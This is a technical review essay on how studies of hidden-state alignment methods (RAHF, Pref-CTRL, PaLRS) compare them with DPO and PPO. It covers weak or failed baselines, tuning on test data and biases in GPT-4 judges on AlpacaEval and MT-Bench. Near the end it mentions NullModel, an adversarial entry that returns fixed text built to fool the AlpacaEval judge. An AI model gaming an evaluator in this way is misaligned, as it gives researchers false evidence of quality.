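The FDA guidance treats this as the central weakness of any study that aims to show similarity, because two treatments that score alike may both have worked or both have failed. A trial has what the guidance calls assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size. In a study meant to prove a new drug better, careless measurement tends to hide the benefit and hurt the researchers' case, but in a non-inferiority study it shrinks the gap between the treatments and helps the researchers reach the conclusion they want.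 A noisy judge shrinks the gap between methods on a benchmark in the same way. If it reverses one verdict in five at random, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.

The CAST experiments have one advantage over most drug trials, because they also tested the starting model. DPO beat it by 13 to 18 points on TL;DR and by 30 to 40 points on answer occurrence, so DPO clearly had an effect. GPT-J's 62.11% is also close to the 61% that *Direct Preference Optimization* reports for DPO from the same SFT model, although the judges differed. But when Zhang and colleagues added a controller trained on the SFT model to the GPT-J DPO model, the win rate rose to 68.55%, a gain of 6.45 points with an interval of 3.52 to 9.47. On LION the same step added 0.88 points with every-token control and 2.34 with prompt-only control, and both intervals include zero. The GPT-J gain is good evidence that CAST can complement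 DPO, but it also means that the DPO model had room to improve and that a stronger DPO run might have scored higher.

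## How strong the RLHF and DPO baselines were

The claim that RAHF outperformed RLHF depends on how well Liu and colleagues ran RLHF. They trained every baseline themselves, starting from Llama-2-7B, and tested them on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | 44.69 |
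| HIR (supervised training on feedback rewritten as instructions) | 61.81 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 73.48 |
| DPO | 83.68 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44 |

PPO comes last, 29 points below plain SFT. That gap is about 12 standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. Human evaluators also preferred RAHF's answers to PPO's in 88% of comparisons.

SFT is the first stage of RLHF, so a developer whose PPO run scored 29 points below the SFT model would discard the run and keep the earlier model. RAHF's 43-point lead over PPO is therefore a lead over a failed training run, and it provides very little evidence of how RAHF compares with RLHF.

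### What went wrong with PPO

There are three obvious suspects: the starting model, the reward model and the training settings.

The starting model seems to me the most likely explanation for PPO's result, though the published details don't confirm it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and used the result as the starting point for all methods. They then did the preference training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The SFT baseline learned to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred answers. DPO used this SFT model as its reference and probably started from it too, since with LoRA the reference is usually the same model with the adapter switched off. PPO apparently did not start from the SFT model. If it had, and the training had then changed nothing, it would have matched the SFT baseline's score of 73.48%.

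Liu and colleagues do not report the starting model's AlpacaEval score, which would settle whether PPO improved the model. If the starting model scored 35%, PPO improved it by 10 points. If it scored 50%, PPO made it worse. Other benchmarks suggest that PPO did not badly damage the model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.94% to 17.51%, the highest score in the paper's main comparison. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it rose from 42.71% to 48.22%. The PPO model could still reason about as well as its rivals, but GPT-4 and the volunteers disliked its answers. This would fit a model that had never seen UltraFeedback's style of answer.

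The paper gives the reward model's training settings (three passes over the data at a learning rate of 9.65e-6) but not its accuracy on held-out pairs, so readers cannot tell whether it learned the preferences. Even so, a mediocre reward model alone would not explain the result. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback. It scored only 61.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers (guessing scores about 50). PPO with that reward model still raised their starting model's average over 11 benchmarks from 56.8 to 62.2.

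The settings are the hardest to judge, because the paper reports one set for each method.

| | PPO | DPO | RAHF-SCIT, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | DeepSpeed-Chat | TRL | Their own code |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Learning rate | 5e-7 | 2e-5 | 3e-4 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 16 |
| Length of training | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 500 steps |
| Strength setting | KL coefficient 0.2 | β = 0.1 | α = 5 |
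| Other strengths reported | None | None | α = 1 and α = 10 |

An epoch is one pass over the training data. The learning rates are not comparable across columns, since LoRA usually needs a higher rate than training all the weights. Liu and colleagues write that they adapted DeepSpeed-Chat's settings for PPO, but they don't explain how they chose the new values. They also show no curve of reward or KL during training, which would normally reveal whether a PPO run was failing. Ivison and colleagues found that tuning the KL coefficient mattered for performance.

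### RAHF's lead over DPO

DPO is a much stronger baseline in this paper. It beat SFT by 10 points, so the training clearly worked, and RAHF-SCIT beat DPO by 3.8 points.

With $p_1 = 0.8744$, $p_2 = 0.8368$ and 805 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{805}} \approx 0.0175$$

or 1.75 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.2 points in RAHF-SCIT's favour. For RAHF-Dual, which led by 3.3 points, it runs from −0.2 to 6.8. This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. They are answers to the same prompts, so a paired calculation would probably give a narrower interval, but it needs the verdict on each prompt. Neither version allows for what would happen if someone trained the models again.

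Both variants comfortably match this particular DPO model by the standard of non-inferiority. The results with Mistral-7B as the starting model point the same way, with RAHF-Dual at 94.19% and DPO at 91.63%. It is unclear how close these DPO models came to the best that DPO can do, and Liu and colleagues treated the two methods differently. For RAHF, they tried three values of the strength α and three ranges of layers, and measured each on AlpacaEval itself.

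| Setting | RAHF-SCIT (%) | RAHF-Dual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 5, middle layers (main result) | 87.44 | 86.98 |
| α = 1 | 70.28 | 73.74 |
| α = 10 | 67.50 | 70.67 |
| Lower layers | 62.40 | 58.32 |
| Upper layers | 76.25 | 26.93 |

All eight alternatives fall below DPO's 83.68%, most by more than 10 points. RAHF beats DPO only at the setting in the first row.

They may still have chosen α = 5 before seeing the scores. They write that the settings for the final step follow earlier work on representation engineering, in which case α = 5 was also a default. Even if they did pick the best of three values, that wouldn't inflate the score much, because the runner-up is 17 points behind. But someone with a new model has no obvious way to find the right value. On the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover knowledge and reasoning, RAHF-SCIT did best at α = 10, averaging 57.72 against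 57.27 at α = 5. A developer who tuned α on those benchmarks would have chosen 10, which scored 67.50% on AlpacaEval, 16 points below DPO.

DPO had one run, with one β and one learning rate. If it too had been run three times, with different values of β, and the best result had gone into the table, its score would have been the same or higher.

The two methods were also trained on different data. Liu and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback training set into three parts and trained DPO on the first. RAHF used the first part to train its helper models and the second to fit the final adapter. For SCIT, the fitting took 500 steps of 16 examples, or 8,000 examples. PPO also took its prompts from the second part, but DPO didn't use it. This gave RAHF an advantage over DPO, though a smaller one than 8,000 extra preference pairs would have, because the fitting step doesn't use the preference labels.

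### Pref-CTRL and DPO at default settings

Pref-CTRL is a successor to RE-Control, the method that corrects the last hidden state at each token by climbing a value network's slope. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, pointed out that RE-Control's value network learns only from reward scores and never sees which of two answers people preferred. They added a loss for that,

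$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V_\phi(s^{\mathrm{pref}}) - V_\phi(s^{\mathrm{rej}})\big)$$

where $s^{\mathrm{pref}}$ and $s^{\mathrm{rej}}$ are the hidden states at the end of the preferred and the rejected answer. This is the Bradley–Terry comparison once more. A third term keeps the network's value for the model's own answer close to its value for the preferred one.

The Pref-CTRL paper concludes that its method "matches the performance of a strong fine-tuned baseline such as DPO". Its results table covers two starting models and two datasets, with three model judges for each combination. DPO has the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its lead averages 1.8 points over all 12. With GPT-5.1 as judge, DPO leads in all four comparisons, by 4.0 points on average, while with DeepSeek's model its average lead is only 0.3. Each test has 1,000 prompts, so a gap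 of 2 or 3 points in any one comparison could easily be chance. DPO's lead in 10 of 12 is less likely to be chance, though the comparisons share prompts and models and are far from independent.

This DPO baseline was not strong. Ashrafi and colleagues trained it with the TRL library's default configuration, LoRA at rank 8, β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-6. That learning rate is a quarter of the one Liu and colleagues used for DPO with LoRA. Ashrafi and colleagues report no search over any of these settings. Training ran for 10,000 steps, apparently with 16 pairs per step, or 160,000 pairs in total. That is about one pass over HH-RLHF but less than half of the other dataset, SHP, which has 349,000 training pairs from Reddit. For Pref-CTRL, by contrast, they chose the step size and the number of steps from preliminary validation results.

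The DPO baseline was probably weak, but that does not help the claim. If a lightly trained DPO model is already slightly ahead of Pref-CTRL, a better one would most likely be further ahead. Judging by the table, Pref-CTRL comes close to default DPO without changing the model's weights, and Ashrafi and colleagues say roughly the same elsewhere in the paper.

This paper's comparison may have disadvantaged RE-Control more than DPO. Ashrafi and colleagues ran RE-Control with the same generation settings as their own method, Pref-CTRL, using 100 steps per token and a step size of 0.5 on HH-RLHF. Kong and colleagues had used 30 steps of that size with the same Vicuna-7B model, and had found that too many steps ruin the text. Some of Pref-CTRL's improvement over RE-Control could therefore come from settings that suit RE-Control badly.

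### PaLRS and DPO in 39 updates

La Cava and Tagarelli compared PaLRS, which adds a fixed vector computed from 100 preference pairs, with DPO and SimPO on five models. They tested the models on GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Because DPO and SimPO normally need more data, the researchers trained both on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and kept the best score across the three sizes.

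They report the outcome as percentage gains of PaLRS over its rivals. Dividing PaLRS's scores by those gains recovers the rivals' scores, which can then stand next to the scores of the untouched models. (All figures are percentages of problems solved. For GSM8K the rival is apparently the better of DPO and SimPO. For HumanEval it is SimPO, which did at least as well as DPO on every model.)

| Model | GSM8K: untouched | GSM8K: rival | GSM8K: PaLRS | HumanEval: untouched | HumanEval: rival | HumanEval: PaLRS |
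|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 43 | 48 |
| Llama 3B | 62 | 62 | 70 | 60 | 61 | 67 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | about 75 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 41 | 53 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| OLMo 7B | 75 | about 75 | 77 | 52 | 55 | 60 |

Preference training improved scores little, except on Llama 1B. Across the five models, it gained about 1 point on GSM8K and 3 on HumanEval, while PaLRS gained about 7 on both. Comparing PaLRS with preference training is therefore close to comparing it with the unmodified model.

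The training settings show why DPO changed so little. Training took about 10 updates with 100 pairs (three epochs, 32 pairs per update), about 16 with 1,000 pairs, and 39 with 10,000 pairs (one epoch, 256 pairs per update). The learning rate rose from near zero to its full value over the first 5, 10 and 20 of those updates, respectively. Warm-up therefore took about half of the largest run, and the full rate in that run was 5e-7. La Cava and Tagarelli also doubled β for that run, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Ashrafi and colleagues' DPO baseline, which was not thorough either, had 10,000 updates.

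SimPO had a much shorter warm-up and higher learning rates, but the same small number of updates. La Cava and Tagarelli cite recommended practice from NVIDIA and TRL for their choices, and each choice looks reasonable on its own. But large batches and a long warm-up are suited to runs of hundreds or thousands of updates, and in a run of 39 they leave hardly any training.

La Cava and Tagarelli treated PaLRS differently. For each model and task, they report the best random seed, token position, layer and strength that a grid search found. The seed determines which 100 pairs go into the vector, and the ten best combinations have ten different seeds. Their strengths range from 0.2 to 0.8. The paper recommends tuning the strength on held-out preference data but does not describe doing so, and the search seems to have used the benchmark scores themselves.

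A search like that can produce gains by chance. Suppose a steering vector has no real effect but flips 15 answers in 100 at random, some from wrong to right and some the other way. The change in score then has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Someone who tries 50 such vectors independently and reports the best will see an average gain of nearly 9 points, which is more than PaLRS's average gain of 7. The paper doesn't give the number of combinations tried, and real settings overlap, which reduces the effect. PaLRS's gains may therefore be real, but nobody can tell from the published scores how much of them would remain on new problems.

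The benchmarks add some uncertainty. La Cava and Tagarelli used TinyBenchmarks, shortened versions of standard tests with an average estimation error of up to 2%, and they treat any gain consistently above 2% as significant. But they express gains relative to the starting score, so Llama 8B's rise on HumanEval from 78% to 80% is reported as a 2.56% gain, which is above the threshold, although the score rose by only 2 percentage points.

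### PPO when someone tunes it

By 2024, DPO had the best results on academic benchmarks, but companies still used PPO for products such as ChatGPT. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether PPO was worse or researchers were running it badly.

Part of their answer is theoretical. They prove that any policy PPO can reach from a given set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

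$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A policy that gives the first answer probability 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody judged the third answer. PPO's KL penalty rules out that policy because the reference model never gives the third answer. This case is extreme, since real language models give every answer some probability. But in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO still raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

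Xu, Fu and colleagues found that three PPO settings mattered most: advantage normalisation, large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of freezing it. The advantage is how much better an answer turned out than the critic predicted, and normalising rescales these amounts within each batch to prevent wildly large updates. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to competitive programming. Liu and colleagues list none of the three among their PPO settings, and their batch size was 64.

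Ivison and colleagues' comparison is probably the more useful one for judging RAHF, because they trained DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs, used UltraFeedback as one of their datasets, and started from a 13-billion-parameter SFT model derived from Llama 2. That starting model averaged 56.8 across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
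|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperforms DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. On instruction following, the category that includes AlpacaEval, training on UltraFeedback raised the model's score from 44.2 to 52.8 with DPO and to 54.4 with PPO. Liu and colleagues used the same data and the same family of models, but in their experiment PPO scored 39 points lower than DPO. The model sizes and exact tests differ, but such a large difference in results almost certainly comes from how each group ran PPO.

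The table also shows that the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average varies by more than 6 points across datasets, and training on Chatbot Arena's pairs with either method left the model worse than SFT did. Poor training pairs alone can therefore make a DPO baseline weak.

However, PPO does not always beat DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, published in 2026, compares six preference methods on several small models. PPO scored 4.94 to DPO's 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but 6.23 to DPO's 6.45 on Llama-3.2-3B, and the two were almost level on a third model. ORPO, another of the six methods, matched DPO's 4.70 on SmolLM-3B but scored only 2.12 on Llama-3.2-3B, where the untrained starting point was 6.33. Such a low score on one model is a reason to check the training run, not evidence that ORPO never works, and the same applies to RAHF's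 PPO result.

### How much better DPO can get

Ordinary DPO learns offline, from a fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO first trains a reward model on those pairs. The policy then generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The cycle repeats a few times without further human judgements.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) measured the difference under controlled conditions in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. A separate "golden" reward model both supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the true preferences were known. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and kept the optimiser, learning rate and batch size the same. Each win rate is the average of the win rate against the starting model's answers and the win rate against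 the preferred answers in the data.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.26 | 0.92 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 | 2.67 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 1.55 |

Iterative DPO was behind offline DPO after one and two rounds, but 9 points ahead after three, and it took about three times as long. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's own method, DP3O, stays offline but replaces the hard labels in the DPO loss with probabilities estimated by the reward model, and it gained nearly 5 points. They attribute much of the difference to the separate reward model, which judged new answers more accurately than the preference model implicit in a DPO policy.

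Noisy labels can put iterative DPO behind offline DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO was still ahead, by 54.40% to 49.13%. At 45%, which is close to random labelling, it fell to 11.33% while offline DPO scored 37.62%, because each round trained on the mistakes of a bad reward model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the kind of answers DPO benefits from changes during training, so fresh answers from the policy are not always the best training data.

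A more basic reason not to treat plain DPO as a stand-in for RLHF is that the derivation of their equivalence assumes the policy can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong when the policy can't, even with unlimited and perfectly clean data.

DPO can lower a policy's average reward, as in an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. If nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third answers, the first usually wins and DPO increases θ. This makes the second answer, which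 is the best of the three, less likely. At θ = 1 the average reward has dropped to about 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would optimize the average reward directly and decrease θ.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction to DPO that adds variables to the loss to account for what the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Plain DPO raised accuracy from 25.37% to 27.06%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.26%.

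The DP3O and AuxDPO results need the same suspicion as the hidden-state results, because both are new methods tested against plain DPO, and their developers had no more reason than anyone else to tune that baseline hard. The 12-point gap on MMLU-Pro is large enough to raise doubts about the DPO run. The iterative DPO result is somewhat safer, since the paper was promoting DP3O and iterative DPO was a rival method. Still, versions of DPO trained on the same pairs differed by 5 to 12 points, which makes RAHF's 3.8-point lead over a single DPO run look fragile.

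### Default settings as a fair test

This standard may be too high for most people who use DPO. They have one dataset, a few GPUs and a library with default settings, and they want to know whether a new method beats DPO as they would run it. Using the defaults is common. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of how language models cooperate in conversation, trained its DPO model with LoRA, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-6, the same β and learning rate as in Pref-CTRL. The defaults were a sensible choice there because the study's stated aim was to see how preference training affects the task, and it did not try to find the best possible policy.

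The reply has some merit, because PPO in particular is notoriously hard to get right, and a method that works on the first attempt has an advantage over one that needs an expert. If Liu and colleagues had claimed that RAHF is easier to run successfully than PPO, their failed PPO run would be evidence for that claim.

But the argument requires default settings on both sides. RAHF may meet that condition, if α = 5 really came from earlier work. PaLRS doesn't, because each model and task had its own seed, layer and strength, and the wrong strength makes a model worse than no steering. Its DPO runs weren't quite typical either, since few people would stop after 39 updates.

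Hidden-state methods should also be compared with the DPO training they would replace, and a developer aligning a model for release does not run DPO just once at β = 0.1. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a family of open models, swept the learning rate, KL penalty and batch size for offline DPO, length-normalised DPO and online DPO, then compared ways of combining offline and online training. None of the hidden-state papers discussed here has tested its method against a DPO model developed that thoroughly.

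## What AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and other model judges can show

RAHF's 3.8-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is based entirely on GPT-4's choices between answers. The lead matters only if GPT-4 chooses roughly as people would (premise P2). Model judges agree with human preferences when the models they compare are far apart. But RAHF and DPO are close, and which of two close models wins can depend on the length of the answers, the benchmark or the judge.

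### How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench work

AlpacaEval consists of 805 prompts from five existing collections, most of them simple instructions. The tested model answers each prompt once. A judge model then compares that answer with a stored reference answer, with the two shown in random order, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer. Liu and colleagues used the first version, with text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. The second version, now the default, uses GPT-4 Turbo in both roles and is much harder. GPT-4's win rate is 95.3% on the first version and 23.6% on the second.

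According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its developers compared GPT-4's verdicts with four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than one person agreed with the majority of the other three (65.7%). However, a rule that always picks the longer answer, regardless of content, scored 62.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the length rule achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over guessing.

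A judge's errors on individual pairs partly cancel out in a win rate. Across 22 models, win rates from GPT-4 and from people had a correlation of 0.94. But those models ranged from the original LLaMA-7B to OpenAI's models, and a judge can rank such a varied group well and still misorder two models of similar quality.

Scores near the top are hard to interpret too. The Mistral-7B model that Liu and colleagues trained with RAHF-Dual scored 94.19%, close to GPT-4 (95.3%, with a standard error of 0.7) and ahead of the 2023 versions of Claude (88.4%) and ChatGPT (86.1%). It is more likely that the test is too easy to separate the best models than that a seven-billion-parameter model is as good as GPT-4.

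MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10, without comparing them with another model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That is higher than AlpacaEval's 69.2%, but the two studies used different models and questions, and judges agree more easily when one answer is plainly better.

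### Longer answers

Model judges tend to favour long answers. When one answer in a pair was clearly longer, AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge picked it 68% of the time. This could be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more useful information. To find out how much length alone matters, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on the second version of the benchmark with instructions to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible.

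| Model | Raw win rate (%), usual prompt | Raw, concise to detailed | Corrected, usual prompt | Corrected, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (November 2023) | 50.0 | 22.9 to 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
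| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 to 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 preview's raw score by 41 points. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its score from 15.7% to 24.4%, and that 8.7-point gain is more than twice RAHF's lead over DPO.

The corrected columns come from a regression. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's choices with

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

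where $\theta$ is the model's general strength, $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of prompt $x$ and $\psi$ the model's sensitivity to that difficulty. $\Delta L$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the reference answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the influence of length on the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. After fitting, they set $\Delta L$ to zero and recompute the win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 1. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, about 68%, and its corrected rate is 50%.

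This correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement fell just short of significance in Dubois and colleagues' own test (p = 0.07). The correction nearly removes the gap between Mixtral's scores for concise and detailed answers, but the gap for the June 2023 GPT-4 is still 12 points, down from 14. Some of that remaining gap may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out things the user needed.

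Open models with preference training lost the most places when Dubois and colleagues applied the correction. For example, a preference-trained Mistral model from Contextual AI had a raw win rate of 33.2%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4, in a July 2024 copy of the leaderboard in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page by the software company Klu. After correction, the Mistral model had 29.7% and GPT-4 had 38.1%.

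RAHF's Mistral model is also an open model with preference training, so its answer lengths would be worth knowing. The paper gives neither lengths nor length-controlled scores for any method. RAHF's code page reports that the Mistral result was submitted to the AlpacaEval leaderboard and was the best there among 7B models at the time, but the page doesn't give a length either. AlpacaEval's repository lists a submission named "Mistral-7B+RAHF-DUAL+LoRA", and the leaderboard has a column for answer length. Comparing the model with DPO would also require the length of the DPO model's answers.

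In a sample from the paper's appendix, the PPO model wrote an executive summary of a website in about 60 words, while the DPO model and RAHF-Dual each wrote well over 200. If this was typical, length could explain part of PPO's very low win rate, but the sample gives little reason to think that RAHF beat DPO by writing more. The evidence is weak on both points because it is a single example that Liu and colleagues picked for display.

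### Order, self-preference and an answer that never changes

The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* paired two answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, so that they would be similar in quality, and showed each pair to judges in both orders. Most judges favoured whichever answer came first. According to *Judging LLM as a Judge with MT Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an online summary of the paper, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, or 77.5% when the prompt included worked examples.

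Similar answers are the hardest for model judges to compare, and they are the relevant case for RAHF and DPO. AlpacaEval shuffles the order of the answers so that order doesn't systematically favour one model, but this can't make verdicts on close pairs reliable. MT-Bench's scores avoid order effects because GPT-4 sees only one model's answer at a time.

Later work has mostly confirmed these biases in newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and a software-development benchmark, collecting more than 150,000 verdicts. It measured separately whether a judge gives the same verdict when an identical prompt is repeated and when the answers are swapped, because random inconsistency needs a different remedy from a preference for the first answer. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read both images and text were still sensitive to answer order,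 and even more sensitive to padding that lengthened an answer without changing its meaning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes of 5–15% for order bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own model family. These are rough figures from a secondary table, and the true sizes vary with the judge and the task.

Self-preference is probably the least worrying of the three biases. The RAHF and DPO models both started from Llama-2-7B and learned from the same dataset, so neither is obviously more similar to GPT-4. The 2023 MT-Bench study had too little data to determine whether its judges favoured their own answers, though *MM-JudgeBias* later found this tendency.

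The strongest evidence against AlpacaEval is the top entry on its leaderboard, NullModel, an adversarial submission that returns the same fixed text whatever the prompt. It has a length-controlled win rate of 86.46% against GPT-4 Turbo, while the best ordinary entry has 78.54%. Its text is designed to exploit the judge, and nothing suggests that Liu and colleagues did anything similar. But NullModel shows that useless answers can get a very high win rate, and that controlling for length does not prevent this.

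Klu describes AlpacaEval as stale as of October 2026 because its leaderboard last changed on December 27, 2024, and has no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge in August 2025, but those scores are not comparable with the published ones. Klu recommends Arena-Hard-Auto, another automatic benchmark, or the human votes on Arena instead. MT-Bench remains in use, though Shi and colleagues use it to test judges, not to rank chat models. The age of the two benchmarks doesn't invalidate Liu and colleagues' comparison, which they made when both were current, but it makes RAHF's scores hard to compare with those of recent models.

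### RAHF on MT-Bench

Liu and colleagues ran the same Llama-2 models on both benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. If both benchmarks measured the same quality, they should rank the methods similarly.

| Method | First turn | Second turn | Average | Place on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-Dual | 6.195 | 5.276 | 5.736 | 2nd |
| DPO | 6.150 | 5.206 | 5.678 | 3rd |
| RAHF-SCIT | 5.925 | 5.088 | 5.506 | 1st |
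| PPO | 4.681 | 4.888 | 4.784 | 6th |
| SFT | 5.156 | 4.388 | 4.772 | 4th |
| HIR | 4.663 | 4.421 | 4.541 | 5th |

(The paper prints 6.013 for SFT's first turn. Its eight category scores average 5.156, which also fits the printed overall average, so 6.013 looks like a misprint.)

RAHF-SCIT, the winner on AlpacaEval, scores lower than DPO on both turns of MT-Bench and trails it by 0.172 overall. RAHF-Dual leads DPO by 0.058, or about 9 points out of the 1,600 available across 160 answers. The paper gives no error bars. If the difference between two models' scores on a question typically varied by 2 points, the standard error over 80 questions would be about 0.22, which is nearly four times RAHF-Dual's lead and larger than RAHF-SCIT's deficit. These results therefore don't separate the three models.

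PPO's result is more surprising, because it scores very slightly above SFT on MT-Bench after trailing it by 29 points on AlpacaEval. It also has the best first-turn score in coding, 2.8 out of 10. MT-Bench contains more mathematics, coding and reasoning than a typical set of chat instructions, and the PPO model did relatively well in those areas. How bad PPO looks therefore depends partly on the questions, but it still trails DPO by 0.9 on MT-Bench, and this run remains a poor baseline.

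The paper's text describes RAHF's results more favorably than its table supports. Liu and colleagues write that RAHF had the highest first-turn score in six of the eight categories. In the table it leads in four, with the SCIT variant ahead in role-play and humanities and the Dual variant ahead in reasoning and mathematics. They also write that RAHF did notably better than the baselines in science and engineering, but DPO has the top score there, with 9.1 against 8.7 and 8.3 for the two RAHF variants. Counting a category for RAHF when either variant wins it also gives RAHF two chances to DPO's one. Compared with DPO individually, SCIT wins four categories and loses four, while Dual wins four, loses three and ties one.

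RAHF's advantage on MT-Bench is much clearer with Mistral-7B as the starting model. RAHF-Dual averages 6.06 and DPO 5.18. Under the same assumption, this lead of 0.88 would be about four standard errors, making it the paper's best automatic result for RAHF over DPO. On AlpacaEval, RAHF-Dual's lead with Mistral is 2.6 points, about two standard errors.

Two details make the Mistral result harder to interpret. First, DPO's average is only 0.04 above SFT's 5.14, whereas on Llama-2 DPO gained 0.9 over SFT. Either DPO happened not to help Mistral on these questions, or that training run was weak. Second, most of RAHF's lead comes from the follow-up questions. It leads by 0.50 on the first turn and by 1.27 on the second, where the SFT and DPO models' scores drop by 0.6 to 0.7 points and RAHF-Dual's doesn't drop. All the models were trained on single-turn conversations, so RAHF may have preserved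 the starting model's ability to handle a longer exchange. That would be an advantage, but a different one from learning people's preferences better. Liu and colleagues report no Mistral results for SCIT or PPO.

### Pref-CTRL under three judges

The evaluation of Pref-CTRL, the 2026 successor to RE-Control, shows more clearly how much the judge matters, because three judges evaluated the same answers. Ashrafi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Hermes3-8B on 1,000 prompts each from SHP (a set of Reddit questions) and HH-RLHF. The judges compared each answer with the one people had preferred in the dataset. Each cell in the table gives DPO's figure first, then Pref-CTRL's.

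| Data and model | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (%) | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | 71.8 / 73.5 | 70.7 / 70.0 | 56.3 / 53.7 | −2.342 / −2.454 |
| SHP, Hermes3 | 83.5 / 80.4 | 79.1 / 76.4 | 65.8 / 61.4 | −2.153 / −2.166 |
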